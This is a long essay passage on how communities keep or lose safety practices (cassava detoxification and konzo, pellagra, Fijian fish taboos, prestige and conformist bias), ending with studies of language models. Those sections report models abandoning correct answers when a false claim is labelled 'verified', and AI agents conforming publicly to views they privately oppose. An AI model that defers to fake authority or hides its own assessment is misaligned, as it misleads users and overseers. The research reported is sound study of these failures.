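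In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, women took shortcuts even though they knew the immediate risk. Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, studied villages in the Bandundu region, where people had traditionally soaked cassava roots for four or five nights. After a highway to the capital opened in 1975, traders came with lorries and asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because well-soaked roots broke up on the journey. Women who needed money then cut the soaking further, sometimes to a single night.

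Nearly all of the 50 women interviewed individually said they soaked their own family's cassava for three nights. But according to the group discussions, most families in the dry season ate the roots they had prepared in a hurry for sale. The women knew that this food often made people sick within hours. They shortened the process mainly to sell more and save time.

Bas-Zaire, a neighbouring region without konzo, had supplied the capital with cassava for decades. All 20 women interviewed there soaked their cassava for at least four nights and considered four the absolute minimum. None of the Bandundu women mentioned a minimum. Banea and colleagues attribute the difference partly to better markets and less severe poverty in Bas-Zaire. They also point to the food. People in Bas-Zaire ate a steamed loaf that can be made only from soft, well-soaked roots, while people in Bandundu ate a stiff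 porridge that can be made with flour from roots soaked for one night. This fits Mercier and Morin's explanation well, because cooks making the loaf had a reason to soak the roots for longer that was unrelated to preventing paralysis.

The cyanide levels in flour made with shortcuts, however, support Henrich. Banea and colleagues asked two village women to prepare the same bitter variety in three quick ways. They expected longer soaking and drying to leave less cyanide. Roots soaked for one night and dried whole gave flour with 115 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. Roots soaked for one night and pounded into small pieces gave flour with 26 milligrams per kilogram, but those soaked for two nights before pounding gave flour with 185.

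Drying explains the odd result. Roots soaked for two nights were soft enough for the women to squeeze out most of the water, so the pounded pieces dried quickly in the sun. The enzyme stops working when the pulp gets too dry, which left most of the linamarin in the flour. Pieces from the firmer roots stayed damp, and the enzyme kept working. The roots all came from one harvest, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Even so, a woman who knew that soaking removes poison could reasonably have chosen the most dangerous of the three methods. Banea and colleagues suggested "Stick to grandmother's methods" as advice for places like Bandundu.

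The women of Bandundu could see the sickness that followed a bad meal, but they were much less likely to see how the steps worked together or to connect the meal with a paralysis that came weeks later. The paralysis, konzo, is named after a fetish that hunters in the Congo used with traps to weaken an animal's legs, and people there interpreted the disease as punishment or sorcery for misusing the fetish.

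### High cyanide despite a method that works

People on Idjwi, an island in Lake Kivu, have an effective way to remove cyanide from cassava but are still exposed to it. Residents described drying the roots for four days, heaping them to ferment for three, and drying them for three more. In *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues (2021) followed these steps in a laboratory. The cyanide in a bitter root fell from 200 ppm to the safe level on the fourth day and was undetectable by the sixth. Yet 63 per cent of the 46 pupils they tested on Idjwi had high urinary levels of thiocyanate, a marker of cyanide exposure.

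The researchers suspect that families follow the full method for cassava they sell and take shortcuts with what they eat themselves. They couldn't check, because only four pupils brought samples from home. The laboratory test used only one or two roots of each variety, but it suggests that the last four days of the method often have no effect on the cyanide. Those days may provide a margin for wet weather or unusually toxic roots. A family that stopped on day six would probably come to no harm, but it would have no easy way to tell cassava at day six from cassava at day three.

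Idjwi has had no reported cases of konzo, despite this exposure. Baguma and colleagues compared its pupils with 11 young konzo patients from Burhinyi, on the mainland. Nine of the 11 patients were malnourished, compared with about a quarter of the Idjwi pupils and 30 per cent of healthy pupils in Burhinyi. The number of patients is small, and the disease may have caused some of the malnutrition. But the result fits the chemistry of sulphur and protein, so a family could take the same shortcut for years and become ill only when food ran short.

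Some of the harm may be invisible without careful testing. Kashala-Abotnes, Sombo and colleagues (2018), in *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, assessed 114 young children in Kahemba, a severely affected part of Congo. Children whose household flour contained more cyanide scored somewhat lower on developmental tests, even though none had been recorded as having konzo. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't establish that cyanide was the cause, but the association with fine motor skills remained after adjusting for wealth, nutrition and other factors. Parents would struggle to notice such an effect in their own child, especially if most of the neighbours' children ate the same flour.

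The flour in Kahemba averaged 52 ppm of cyanide, although nearly four-fifths of the households reported soaking their roots for at least three nights. Soaking for more than 72 hours removes about 90 per cent of the cyanide, which isn't enough if the root starts with several hundred ppm. Flour in northern Mozambican markets had about 40 ppm in a normal year and 100 to 200 in a drought year. During a drought, hungry people shorten the processing, but the roots themselves also become more toxic, sometimes too toxic for the traditional method to make safe.

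Copying faithfully can't solve that problem. In a normal year, a woman who soaks her cassava for four nights because her mother did is about as safe as one who knows the chemistry. In a drought, the second woman has a reason to soak it for longer. Knowledge of the chemistry also helped researchers to develop a cheaper precaution, which is to wet the finished flour so that the breakdown halted by drying can start again. Nzwalo and Cliff report that villagers in Mozambique and Tanzania accepted it. But an explanation is not enough for someone who can't afford to wait, as the women of Bandundu couldn't. (Whether reasons help language models to follow safety constraints is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

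### Crops that travelled without their safeguards

Henrich tests his argument against the spread of cassava. In a passage quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *Tradition is smarter than you are*, he writes that the Portuguese took the plant to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Indigenous processing methods. Hundreds of years of cyanide poisoning followed, and effective techniques spread only slowly, according to Collins's summary in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*.

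The history shows that a crop can spread faster than the knowledge of how to prepare it safely. It is weaker evidence that people could not have worked out that knowledge themselves. African farmers developed their own ways of processing cassava, often quite different from Amazonian methods and just as effective. They would have known from the bitterness and acute sickness that something was wrong. Modern outbreaks of konzo also tend to follow drought, war and sudden changes in trade, so they can't be blamed simply on the Portuguese failing to bring a processing method with the crop.

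Maize is the clearer case. Mesoamerican cooks traditionally boil and soak it in water with lime or wood ash. This loosens the hulls, makes a dough that holds together, and releases niacin, a vitamin that the body can't easily absorb from untreated maize. Europeans adopted the crop but generally not the treatment. Poor people who lived mostly on maize then developed pellagra, a disease that causes skin sores, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death. Spanish and Italian doctors described it in the eighteenth century, and it killed many thousands of people in the southern United States in the early twentieth.

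The cause of pellagra was hard to find because treating maize with lime had never looked like a medical precaution. Many American doctors thought the disease was infectious. From 1914 the physician Joseph Goldberger showed otherwise, partly by adding milk, eggs and meat to the meals in orphanages, where pellagra then almost disappeared. Like konzo, pellagra mostly spared people with a varied diet, so a traveller could eat untreated maize for years without getting sick and conclude that the lime only helped to make dough. Mesoamerican cooks may have thought so too. As with the Tukanoan bread, cooks could see a good reason to keep the step, but not the more important one. Europeans who ground their maize dry and ate it as porridge didn't need to make dough, so they left out the lime and lost its protection.

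### How a working precaution hides the danger

In a Nigerian survey, more than 90 per cent of farmers and 70 per cent of food processors did not think of cassava as toxic. People in their area make it into gari, a grated, fermented and roasted meal, and the process removes cyanide unusually well. Their belief was reasonable given what they had seen. If everyone in a village processes cassava properly, nobody there is poisoned by it. This differs from the case of the newcomer who met only the healthy eaters of a deadly mushroom, who lacked evidence because the victims had died.

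People who skip a step may see no harm for a long time. Suppose that skipping the last stage gives a household a 1 per cent chance each year that someone will be paralysed. The first household to skip it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years unharmed. During those years the neighbours see a healthy family with more free time and more cassava to sell, and people tend to copy families like that. Once 100 households are skipping the stage, the village can expect about one case a year, but by then few people may remember the old method.

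The warning comes later still if the step matters only in bad years. After ten good harvests without a case, people would probably think skipping the step was safe, and the first drought could then harm many families at once. During a severe drought in northern Mozambique in 1981, konzo paralysed more than 1,000 people, and investigators at first thought the cause was a virus.

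## Food taboos in Fiji and copying prestigious people

Pregnant women on Yasawa, an island in north-western Fiji, avoid some of the reef foods that villagers prize most, including moray eel and sea turtle. Taste can't explain this custom, though it may explain the slow steps in making Tukanoan bread. The animals that the women avoid are also among those most likely to be poisonous. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) argues that these taboos protect babies before birth and during breastfeeding, and that they last because women learn partly from respected elders. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim but weaker for the second.

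### Which foods women avoid

Ciguatera is a fish poisoning common in the tropics. Its toxins come from a microscopic organism that lives among seaweed, and they build up in large fish that eat smaller ones. Victims have diarrhoea, vomiting and tingling skin, and many feel a burning sensation when they touch cold water. The toxins can also harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk. Villagers have no way to tell a toxic fish from a safe one of the same kind. Most fish of the risky kinds contain too little toxin to make anyone ill, so a woman could eat barracuda many times before it made her ill.

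The three villages in the study had 100 to 250 people each, and reef fish were their main source of protein. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent remembered at least one poisoning. The researchers asked mothers which foods were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Each woman first made her own list, then answered questions about 17 foods, ranging from sharks to yams and fruit.

Of the 70 women who answered about pregnancy, over 87 per cent reported a taboo on each of five toxic sea animals: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. No other food on the checklist passed 37 per cent, and fewer than 5 per cent avoided staples such as cassava. Most kinds of fish never came up in the women's own lists of foods to avoid, so they weren't avoiding fish in general. The taboos weren't limited to rare foods either, since the tabooed kinds made up about 17 per cent of the fish,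 by weight, that local men speared, according to Henrich and Henrich in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*.

The taboos loosen after birth. Reports of a taboo on shark fell from 87 per cent in pregnancy to 52 per cent during breastfeeding, and on turtle from 90 to 30 per cent. Henrich and Henrich suggest this is because nursing mothers need more food and these two animals are the least toxic of the five, although they admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

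### How much poisoning the taboos prevent

To test whether the taboos work, the researchers took detailed histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared how often the same women had fish poisoning at different times of life.

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year | Reduction from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | – |
| Whole pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% |
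| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

Each reduction is one minus the ratio of the two rates, so for the last 28 weeks it is 1 − 0.048/0.070, or 31 per cent. Henrich and Henrich round the last two figures to 30 and 60 per cent. They use the last 28 weeks because many women find the smell of all fish disgusting in the first three months and would avoid some poisonings then even without a taboo.

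The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for the whole difference in rates, they prevent about one poisoning for every four women over a lifetime. This benefit matters when a baby is at risk, but it is too small for any woman to detect from her own experience.

The figures have several weaknesses. They depend on women remembering when they fell ill, sometimes many years later. They also imply only about nine poisonings in pregnancy and roughly as many during breastfeeding. Above all, nearly everyone kept the taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who ignored them. Mothers may also eat differently in other ways, which could lower the rate. But nursing mothers need more food than usual and almost all reported craving fish, so one might have expected more poisonings among them.

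The rate was lowest during breastfeeding, which is odd because women reported fewer taboos then. Dropping the taboos on shark and turtle may have made little difference, since none of the 43 people who could name the fish that caused their latest poisoning blamed either animal. Henrich and Henrich point out that pregnancy makes women more vulnerable to toxins. If so, the 30 per cent figure understates how much the taboos help in pregnancy.

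### Taboos on harmless foods

A minority of women also reported pregnancy taboos on foods they could have eaten safely. These included octopus (37 per cent), porcupine fish (20 per cent), freshwater eel (19 per cent) and meat from land animals (about a fifth), which nearly always meant pork. Some parts of porcupine fish are very toxic, but villagers know how to prepare the fish safely.

Henrich and Henrich explain these taboos as by-products of usually helpful ways of thinking. Meat carries more parasites and germs than plants do, so people may have evolved to accept warnings about it readily. A woman who has heard mixed advice about freshwater eels may apply what she knows about morays to them. Octopus may seem suspicious because it doesn't fit a familiar category. Of 140 adults, 44 per cent called octopus and squid a kind of fish and 39 per cent put them with other animals.

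The researchers tested the explanation for eels in two ways. First, they asked 55 villagers to compare ten kinds of creature, and the villagers judged freshwater eels most similar to morays. Second, they reasoned that women who had received unclear advice about eels would also have received unclear advice about other foods. As expected, women who reported a taboo on freshwater eel agreed with the majority about the rest of the checklist 87 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for other women.

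But a woman who tends to say yes to questions about taboos would produce the same pattern. No woman listed freshwater eel, porcupine fish or pork before hearing the checklist, so some of these reported taboos may be guesses that the questions prompted. This doubt applies less to the explanation for octopus, because some women named it unprompted.

### How women learn the taboos

When the researchers asked women how they had learned the taboos, 77 per cent mentioned their mother, 61 per cent a grandmother and 37 per cent a mother-in-law. Only 4 per cent mentioned their own experience, and all of them also named other people. In two of the villages, Teci and Dalomo, 23 per cent of women also named a *yalewa vuku*, or wise woman, and 31 per cent named elders, most of whom were not close relatives.

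Villagers respect a wise woman for her knowledge of things like medicinal plants, childbirth and infant care, though she holds no formal post. When the researchers asked people in Teci and Dalomo who the wise women were, one woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as anyone else, while 111 people received none. Women were more likely to be nominated if they were older or had a reputation for knowing about plants.

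The women agreed far more about the taboos than about the reasons for them. Some thought that eating shark would give a mother's baby rough skin, or that eating moray would give it smelly joints. Many said they didn't know what would happen, and a few said nothing would. But most expected the community to be angry with a woman who broke a taboo.

The practice is only partly causally opaque. Villagers class barracuda, rock cod and moray eel as "poison fish" because they make adults ill, which is an ordinary reason to avoid them in pregnancy. But pregnant women also avoid sharks and turtles, which villagers don't class as poison fish.

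### The theory of prestige bias

Prestige bias is a preference for copying people whom others respect, attend to and defer to. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an explanation in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Learners do best by copying the most skilled people, but they often need to watch them closely, and they gain that access by offering help, gifts and praise. A newcomer can then find a good person to copy by seeing whom others defer to, without judging anyone's skill. This deference is voluntary, unlike submission to a bully out of fear.

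Copying prestigious people is useful when skill is hard to see. Even an excellent hunter can go for long periods without a large kill. Skill at avoiding danger is even harder to see, because when it works, people don't get sick.

The theory also predicts that people will copy more than they need to. Someone who admires a hunter can't easily tell whether his success comes from his arrows, his early rising, his taste for carrots or his prayers, so copying them all may be sensible. Such copying could preserve a precaution whose purpose nobody knows, along with many habits that do nothing.

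Learning from a prestigious person takes effort, so learners should start with their family and change what they learned there only if respected people act differently and seem to do better. In a village where nearly everyone has the same taboos, most women would have little reason to change theirs. This fits the Fijian answers, in which mothers came up far more often than wise women.

Even a little updating can keep a practice from decaying. Suppose 2 per cent of daughters forget or garble a taboo that their mothers taught them correctly. If mothers are the only source, about half the women will have lost the taboo after 34 generations. Now suppose a tenth of daughters also consult a wise woman who always gets it right. If q is the share of women who know the taboo in one generation, the share in the next is

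q′ = 0.9 × 0.98 × q + 0.1

The first term is the share of women who keep the right version from home without consulting anyone, and the second is the share who consult the wise woman. The share who know the taboo stays the same from one generation to the next when q is 0.1/0.118, so about 85 per cent of women in each generation will continue to know it.

This works only if the wise women are more likely than other people to know the taboo. Otherwise, the taboo disappears almost as fast as before. Henrich and Henrich propose that women with better practices have healthier families and so gain more respect. That could happen over many generations, but preventing one poisoning for every four women would give only a faint signal, and nobody has shown that women who keep the taboos become more respected.

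### Do people copy the prestigious, and are they right to?

*Prestige-biased social learning*, a review by Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), finds mixed evidence for the theory. It notes that the Fijian study measured who had a reputation for knowing about plants, not who knew most about them. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one study found no link between men's knowledge of medicinal plants and their importance in the village, though the people named as important were mostly men with official positions. Another found that good Tsimane hunters were well respected. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters did better on three of four tests, including archery.

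In Bukama, the third village in Fiji, no woman said she had learned the taboos from a wise woman, and only 8 per cent mentioned elders. A luxury resort that opened on village land in 1992 employs about three-quarters of the village's adults. Henrich and Henrich suspect that villagers now respect success in business more than traditional knowledge, and they predict that the taboos will drift over the next few generations. But when the study was done, Bukama's taboos differed from those of the other villages only on octopus. Either the drift had barely begun or mothers and grandmothers can maintain the taboos without much help. Repeating the interviews a generation later would help show which explanation is right.

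Experiments can test more directly whether people copy those whom others copy. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, recruited 269 people for an online quiz in groups of up to ten. The quiz had 100 questions with two possible answers each, and participants could copy another player's answer on any question. In the first 40 questions, some groups could see the other players' scores when choosing whom to copy, while control groups saw only random identification numbers. For the last 60, participants could choose to see either how often each player had been copied earlier or another piece of information.

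Participants who looked at the record of how often each player had been copied chose the most-copied player 97.6 per cent of the time in the groups where scores had guided the earlier copying. They clearly preferred this record to a random number, but they preferred a player's actual score to the record. The theory predicts this, since prestige is supposed to be a substitute for direct evidence of success.

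People didn't copy much, though. In the last 60 questions, they copied 9 per cent of the time in the control groups, 13.5 per cent when they had a useful record of copying but no scores, and 15 per cent when they also had scores. Average marks for the whole quiz were 66.9, 69.7 and 69.5 per cent respectively, differences too small to be reliable. The three best players were all in control groups, where nobody could see how well they were doing, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

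### Is it a bias or just good sense?

Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, argues that much of this evidence doesn't require a special bias. She imagines a pregnant woman in Cambridge who consults her mother, her doctor and the National Health Service website, then gives up soft cheeses that can carry listeria. The woman wants a healthy baby and asks those who are likely to know, so we don't need an evolved tendency to copy prestigious people to explain her choice. Chellappoo thinks the same explanation works for the women in Fiji.

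She argues that a prestige bias would help explain copying only if it were fairly automatic, leading people to copy prestigious people even where prestige was a poor guide, or without knowing they were doing so. If people rely on prestige only when they have reason to think it useful, ordinary goal-directed choice explains their behaviour just as well. Brand and colleagues' results fit her view, because participants stopped using the record of copying when they could see scores. An earlier experiment on designing arrowheads fits it less well, because participants relied on how long others had supposedly looked at a design about as much as on its score, although the viewing times were random. But they had no way of knowing this, so their choices may still have been reasonable.

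The objection is a good one about how learners think, but it matters less to whether the taboos survive. The calculation above works equally well if a tenth of daughters consult the wise woman for sensible reasons. The objection also doesn't explain how the advice came to be right. The Cambridge doctor can draw on bacteriology, while the Fijian wise women had no such research. Villagers could have learned to avoid barracuda from their own experience of poisoning, but it is harder to see how that experience taught them to avoid shark in pregnancy.

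The two accounts also differ on what would make people stop copying. A woman who consults an expert for a reason should stop if she learns that the expert is wrong about fish, but someone with an automatic bias might keep copying.

### When prestige misleads about danger

Copying prestigious people is least reliable when conditions change. The toxicity of reef fish varies between places and over time, and coral bleaching is probably making ciguatera more common. An elder's list of fish to avoid may have been right in her youth but miss a fish that has since become dangerous. People may also keep respecting traditional knowledge after it stops being useful, or stop respecting it while it is still useful, as perhaps happened in Bukama.

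Respected people can also be wrong in their own field. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite an experiment in which anti-vaccination messages seemed to influence people's decisions especially strongly when they came from doctors, although the analysis was exploratory. People also sometimes rely on signs of competence that are easy to fake, such as confidence or a good suit.

Attention from others is harder to fake, but it can attract more attention. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, distinguish prestige that comes from a person's own traits, such as a job title, from prestige that comes from how others treat that person. In the second case, each new follower makes that person more attractive to the next. A few early mistakes about who knows most could then give one person lasting influence, and if the danger is invisible, people may see no obvious failure that would lead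 them to correct those mistakes.

### Whose examples language models follow

A girl in Teci can decide whether to consult a wise woman, but a language model in training can't choose whom it learns from, because its developers select the text, the people who write sample answers and the standards for grading. Learning to predict text gives no extra weight to respected authors, so a claim that thousands of strangers repeat may have more influence than one that an expert makes once. Developers can correct for this by filtering the text or using trusted sources more often. If a few specialists write the examples for a dangerous subject, their role is like that of the wise women, and their mistakes can affect everyone who uses the model.

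Trained language models treat sources differently when those sources are named in a prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and measured how attributing the facts to different invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, much as people use others' attention as a guide. Academic titles had only a weak effect. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

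Trusting a public registry over a stranger is reasonable when there is no other evidence, but it is more worrying if a model abandons an answer it already had right. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested this by asking eight models trivia questions, then adding a note that attributed a particular wrong answer to a verified source. In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers that had been correct without it.

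Kumar and Chopra varied the wording of the note on five models. In all five, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" source the most, so the models weren't just responding to the presence of a note. In most of the eight models, the verified source also had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Training a model not to give in to users may therefore leave it just as likely to adopt a wrong answer from a document.

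The resemblance to prestige bias is only partial. Both experiments tested how trained models use sources in a prompt, not whose examples influence them most during training, and they used trivia and invented facts rather than dangers. The cue is also much weaker than the one in Fiji, where a wise woman's standing rests on the judgement of dozens of neighbours who have known her for years, because anyone who can give a language model a document can write "verified" on it. A more direct test for safety would be to attach that label to a false claim that a poisonous fish is safe to eat, and see whether models that had correctly warned against the fish still did.

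## Copying the majority

A newcomer who can't tell which villagers know the most about poisonous fish can still see what most villagers eat. Copying the most common behaviour doesn't require judging anyone's skill or standing, and it often works well. If 11 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a fish, and form their opinions independently, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. The advantage shrinks if they have copied one another, because their opinions are no longer 11 separate pieces of evidence.

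### What counts as conformist bias

Suppose 60 per cent of a village soak their cassava for four nights and the rest soak it for one. A girl who copies one villager at random has a 60 per cent chance of soaking hers for four, so most such girls will do what most people do. They don't have a conformist bias, which means adopting the commonest behaviour with a probability greater than its share of the population. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, point out that social psychologists usually use "conformity" more loosely. They define the narrower kind with a formula. If a share x of people have practice A and everyone else has practice B, a learner adopts A with probability

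P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

where f is the strength of the bias. With f = 1, the learner might as well copy someone at random. With f = 2, 69 per cent of learners adopt a practice held by 60 per cent. If each generation learns from the last in this way, the share rises to 84 per cent and then 96. Even a weak bias has this effect eventually. With f = 1.1, the practice reaches 99 per cent after 26 generations.

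The formula gives the same result whether or not the practice works. With f = 2, if only 10 per cent of people keep a precaution, about 1 per cent of learners adopt it, and in the next generation about one learner in 6,500 does. The bias that preserves common precautions therefore also eliminates rare ones. A woman who realised during a drought that her cassava needed an extra night of soaking would have trouble spreading the change by example.

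Conformist bias can protect a common precaution when people arrive from places without it. Suppose everyone in a village keeps the precaution, but then a tenth of each generation comes from places where nobody does. If local children copy villagers at random, newcomers included, fewer than half the village will keep the precaution after seven generations. If they copy with a conformist bias of f = 2, the share settles at about 89 per cent. The protection fails if newcomers make up more than about 17 per cent of each generation. At 20 per cent, most villagers still keep the precaution after nine generations, but it almost disappears within another four.

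The outcome also depends on whether learners count people or performances. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, imagine that 31 per cent of people have practice A but perform it 1.5 times as often as the others perform B. If f is 1.5 and learners count people, A falls to 23 per cent in one step and then dies out. If they count performances, A makes up 40 per cent of what they count, so 36 per cent adopt it, and it eventually takes over. A shortcut that people take in public could spread in this way, but when someone avoids a mushroom, others have no performance to count. Training a language model to predict text is closer to counting performances, because a person who posts the same claim 100 times supplies 100 examples unless developers remove the duplicates.

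### Evidence from people, birds and monkeys

Evidence that people have a conformist bias in the strict sense was mixed for a long time, but Morgan and colleagues find that more recent experiments consistently support it. In one experiment, adults judged rotated shapes, saw what the rest of their group had decided, and could then change their answers. Their changes fitted a conformist bias, particularly when they saw more than ten other people's decisions.

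Among non-human animals, Morgan and colleagues find strong evidence of disproportionate copying of the majority only in great tits. Researchers trained a few wild birds to open a puzzle box in one of two ways and released them. Untrained birds then adopted the local majority's method more often than its share would predict.

Erica van de Waal and colleagues (2013) tested whether wild vervet monkeys in South Africa would follow a local habit that contradicted their own experience. They offered groups of monkeys pink-dyed and blue-dyed maize, and made one colour taste bitter. Some groups learned to avoid pink and others to avoid blue. Months later, the researchers offered both colours without the bitter taste. Infants new to the food ate the colour their mothers ate. Males that had moved to a group with the opposite preference generally switched to the local colour, although they had learned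 in their old group that it was bitter.

The males gave more weight to their neighbours' behaviour than to their own memories. This doesn't establish a conformist bias, because nearly all of their new neighbours ate the same colour. When x is close to 1, the formula gives almost the same result for f = 1 and f = 2. To tell the two values apart, researchers would need to observe males joining groups divided, say, 60 to 40.

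### The hot stove effect

Copying also corrected the males' mistake about pink maize, which now tasted fine. A male that kept avoiding it would never have found out. This is the hot stove effect, in which a learner who stops trying an option after one bad result never discovers that it was good. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because someone who overrates a food keeps eating it and learns that it is worse than they thought.

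Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated learners choosing repeatedly between two options. The safe option always pays 1, and the risky one pays 1.5 on average but varies a lot. After each choice, a learner moves its estimate of that option's value a fraction α of the way towards the payoff. The learner usually picks the option with the higher estimate, and a number β sets how strictly it does so. In the long run, learners come to prefer the safe option, although it pays less, when

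α(β + 1) > 2

Learners that react strongly to recent results or seldom experiment are therefore the most vulnerable. A learner with α = 0.5 and β = 7 that correctly values the risky option at 1.5 and the safe one at 1 chooses the risky option 97 per cent of the time. If that option then pays 0 once, the learner's estimate of it drops to 0.75, and its chance of choosing it next time drops to 15 per cent. The estimate can't recover until the learner tries the option again.

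Toyokawa and colleagues then put the learners in groups of ten, where each could see the others' choices but not their earnings. Each learner partly followed its own estimates and partly copied the group according to the conformist formula.

Copying could help even when most of the group was wrong. Suppose six of the ten choose the safe option and four the risky one. With f = 2, a learner who only copied would choose the risky option 31 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the disappointed learner would without copying. If copying has a weight of 0.3 in the disappointed learner's decision, its chance of trying the risky option again rises from 15 to about 20 per cent. Some who try again get a good payoff and stay with it. Once most of the group has switched, conformist bias helps to keep it there.

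### When copying the majority makes mistakes worse

If eight of the ten choose the safe option, the disappointed learner has, by the same calculation, only a 12 per cent chance of trying again, so copying reinforces the error. In the simulations, groups that combined a strong conformist bias with heavy reliance on copying could get stuck on either option, depending on where they started. A few strong conformists did little harm as long as the other members kept the group's choices varied.

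The researchers also ran the task online with 185 people working alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. The risky option was better on average in three versions of the task and worse in the fourth. In all four, people who gave more weight to others' choices took the risky option more often, which helped them in the first three versions and hurt them in the fourth. Simulations based on the results suggested that the harm was smaller than the benefit.

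The benefit was modest too. People gave others' choices an average weight of only 8 to 12 per cent, and groups rarely switched from mostly choosing the worse option to mostly choosing the better one. Estimates of f ranged from 1.4 to 1.8, but in three of the four versions they were too uncertain to rule out a value of 1, which would mean no conformist bias.

The worst outcome for these people was a low payment. A deadly mushroom is more like the fourth version, because eating it is worse on average than leaving it alone. Someone who gives up the mushroom after it makes them ill has drawn the right conclusion, and copying neighbours who still eat it could lead them to eat it again. Copying the majority is more useful to someone who gave up a harmless fish because of an unrelated stomach bug.

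### People often make too little use of others

Experiments more often find that people follow others too little than too much, which is not what we would expect if people conformed strongly. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, searched the research on five kinds of task and found 45 studies in which adults gave too little weight to what they could learn from others, and four in which they gave it too much.

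In one kind of task, people estimate a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest, see another participant's estimate, and may then revise their own. Unless one of the two seems better informed, the best policy is to move halfway toward the other's estimate. In all 40 experiments of this kind, people moved less than halfway in at least one condition. In a different task, 12 of 40 people completely ignored the majority's choice, although the majority had received feedback on its choices and they had not. In another, 20 of 55 people always refused to look at free information about others' choices that would have helped them.

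No single explanation fits all of this. Western individualism can't be the whole reason, since researchers have found the same tendency in Japan and China. Knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's doesn't fully explain it either, because people also give too much weight to a stranger's estimate when an experimenter tells them it is their own. They might be guarding against manipulation, but in most of these tasks nobody was trying to persuade them. The count of 45 to four doesn't measure how common the tendency is, because the review left out studies that could have detected it but didn't report on it.

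The review weakens the claim that people readily abandon what they know to join a majority. A person can have a conformist bias while relying little on others, because f measures how sharply people respond to the size of the majority, not how much they rely on it. Low reliance can cancel the effect of this bias. Suppose 90 per cent of a village keep a precaution, and an otherwise undecided learner with f = 2 gives their example 11 per cent of the weight. She adopts the precaution only 55 per cent of the time, so her overall behaviour is not conformist, and a population of such learners wouldn't go from 60 to 96 per cent.

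The adults in these experiments usually had a guess or some feedback of their own that they could overvalue. A child picking mushrooms for the first time has neither, so the review's findings apply less to her. They count more against Henrich's idea that experienced cooks keep tedious steps in preparing cassava because they defer to custom. Danger doesn't always make people listen to others, though. Morin and colleagues cite research on vaccine refusal as evidence that people also underuse others' knowledge outside the laboratory.

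### Language models that follow a wrong majority

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which line matched another after several actors had given the same wrong answer. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapts the method for 12 openly available language models that can process images, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Ovis families. Each model had to match line lengths, colours or numbers of dots. The researchers kept only images for which the model always answered correctly on its own, then added up to ten wrong answers attributed to other participants.

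As the number of wrong answers grew, the models made more mistakes, and some became wrong nearly every time. People in comparable experiments typically level off at an error rate of 30 to 40 per cent with three or four actors. A few of the larger models also levelled off at moderate numbers. When a fifth of the supposed answers were correct, the models made far fewer mistakes, and an even split almost removed the effect. The effect was stronger for harder comparisons, but greater confidence in the right answer didn't reliably protect a model.

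Language models tend to continue patterns, so ten answers of "B" in a prompt could lead to another "B" without any social influence. That doesn't easily explain why the models followed the answers more when the prompt attributed them to scientists or judges than to children or chatbots, or why most models followed them more when told that other participants would see their reply. A model could have learned both tendencies from text about people, without having any reputation to protect.

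The supposed participants had fixed lines, and only one model was responding. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which also used scripted experiments, explains that this design isolates one model's response but can't show how members of a group influence each other. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes simulated discussions between AI agents, which are language models set up to act on their own over several steps. Eighty per cent of the agents in a group privately opposed a view but often went along with it.

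Removing an instruction to fit in from the prompt reduced conformity by 14 percentage points on average across eight models. Removing a statement that the others seemed supportive reduced it by only three points, and agents still conformed when the prompt contained neither. When asked privately after the discussion, the agents underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 points, depending on the model. In this way, a group of agents could continue a practice that most of them had reason to think unsafe.

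### Groups of agents that get stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, followed groups of 50 agents, all running the same language model, over many rounds. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from renewable energy versus fossil fuels to cats versus dogs. At each step, one agent was given a list of the others' current opinions and chose which opinion to support. It had no memory of its earlier answers.

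Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. An agent then chose A with a probability close to

½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

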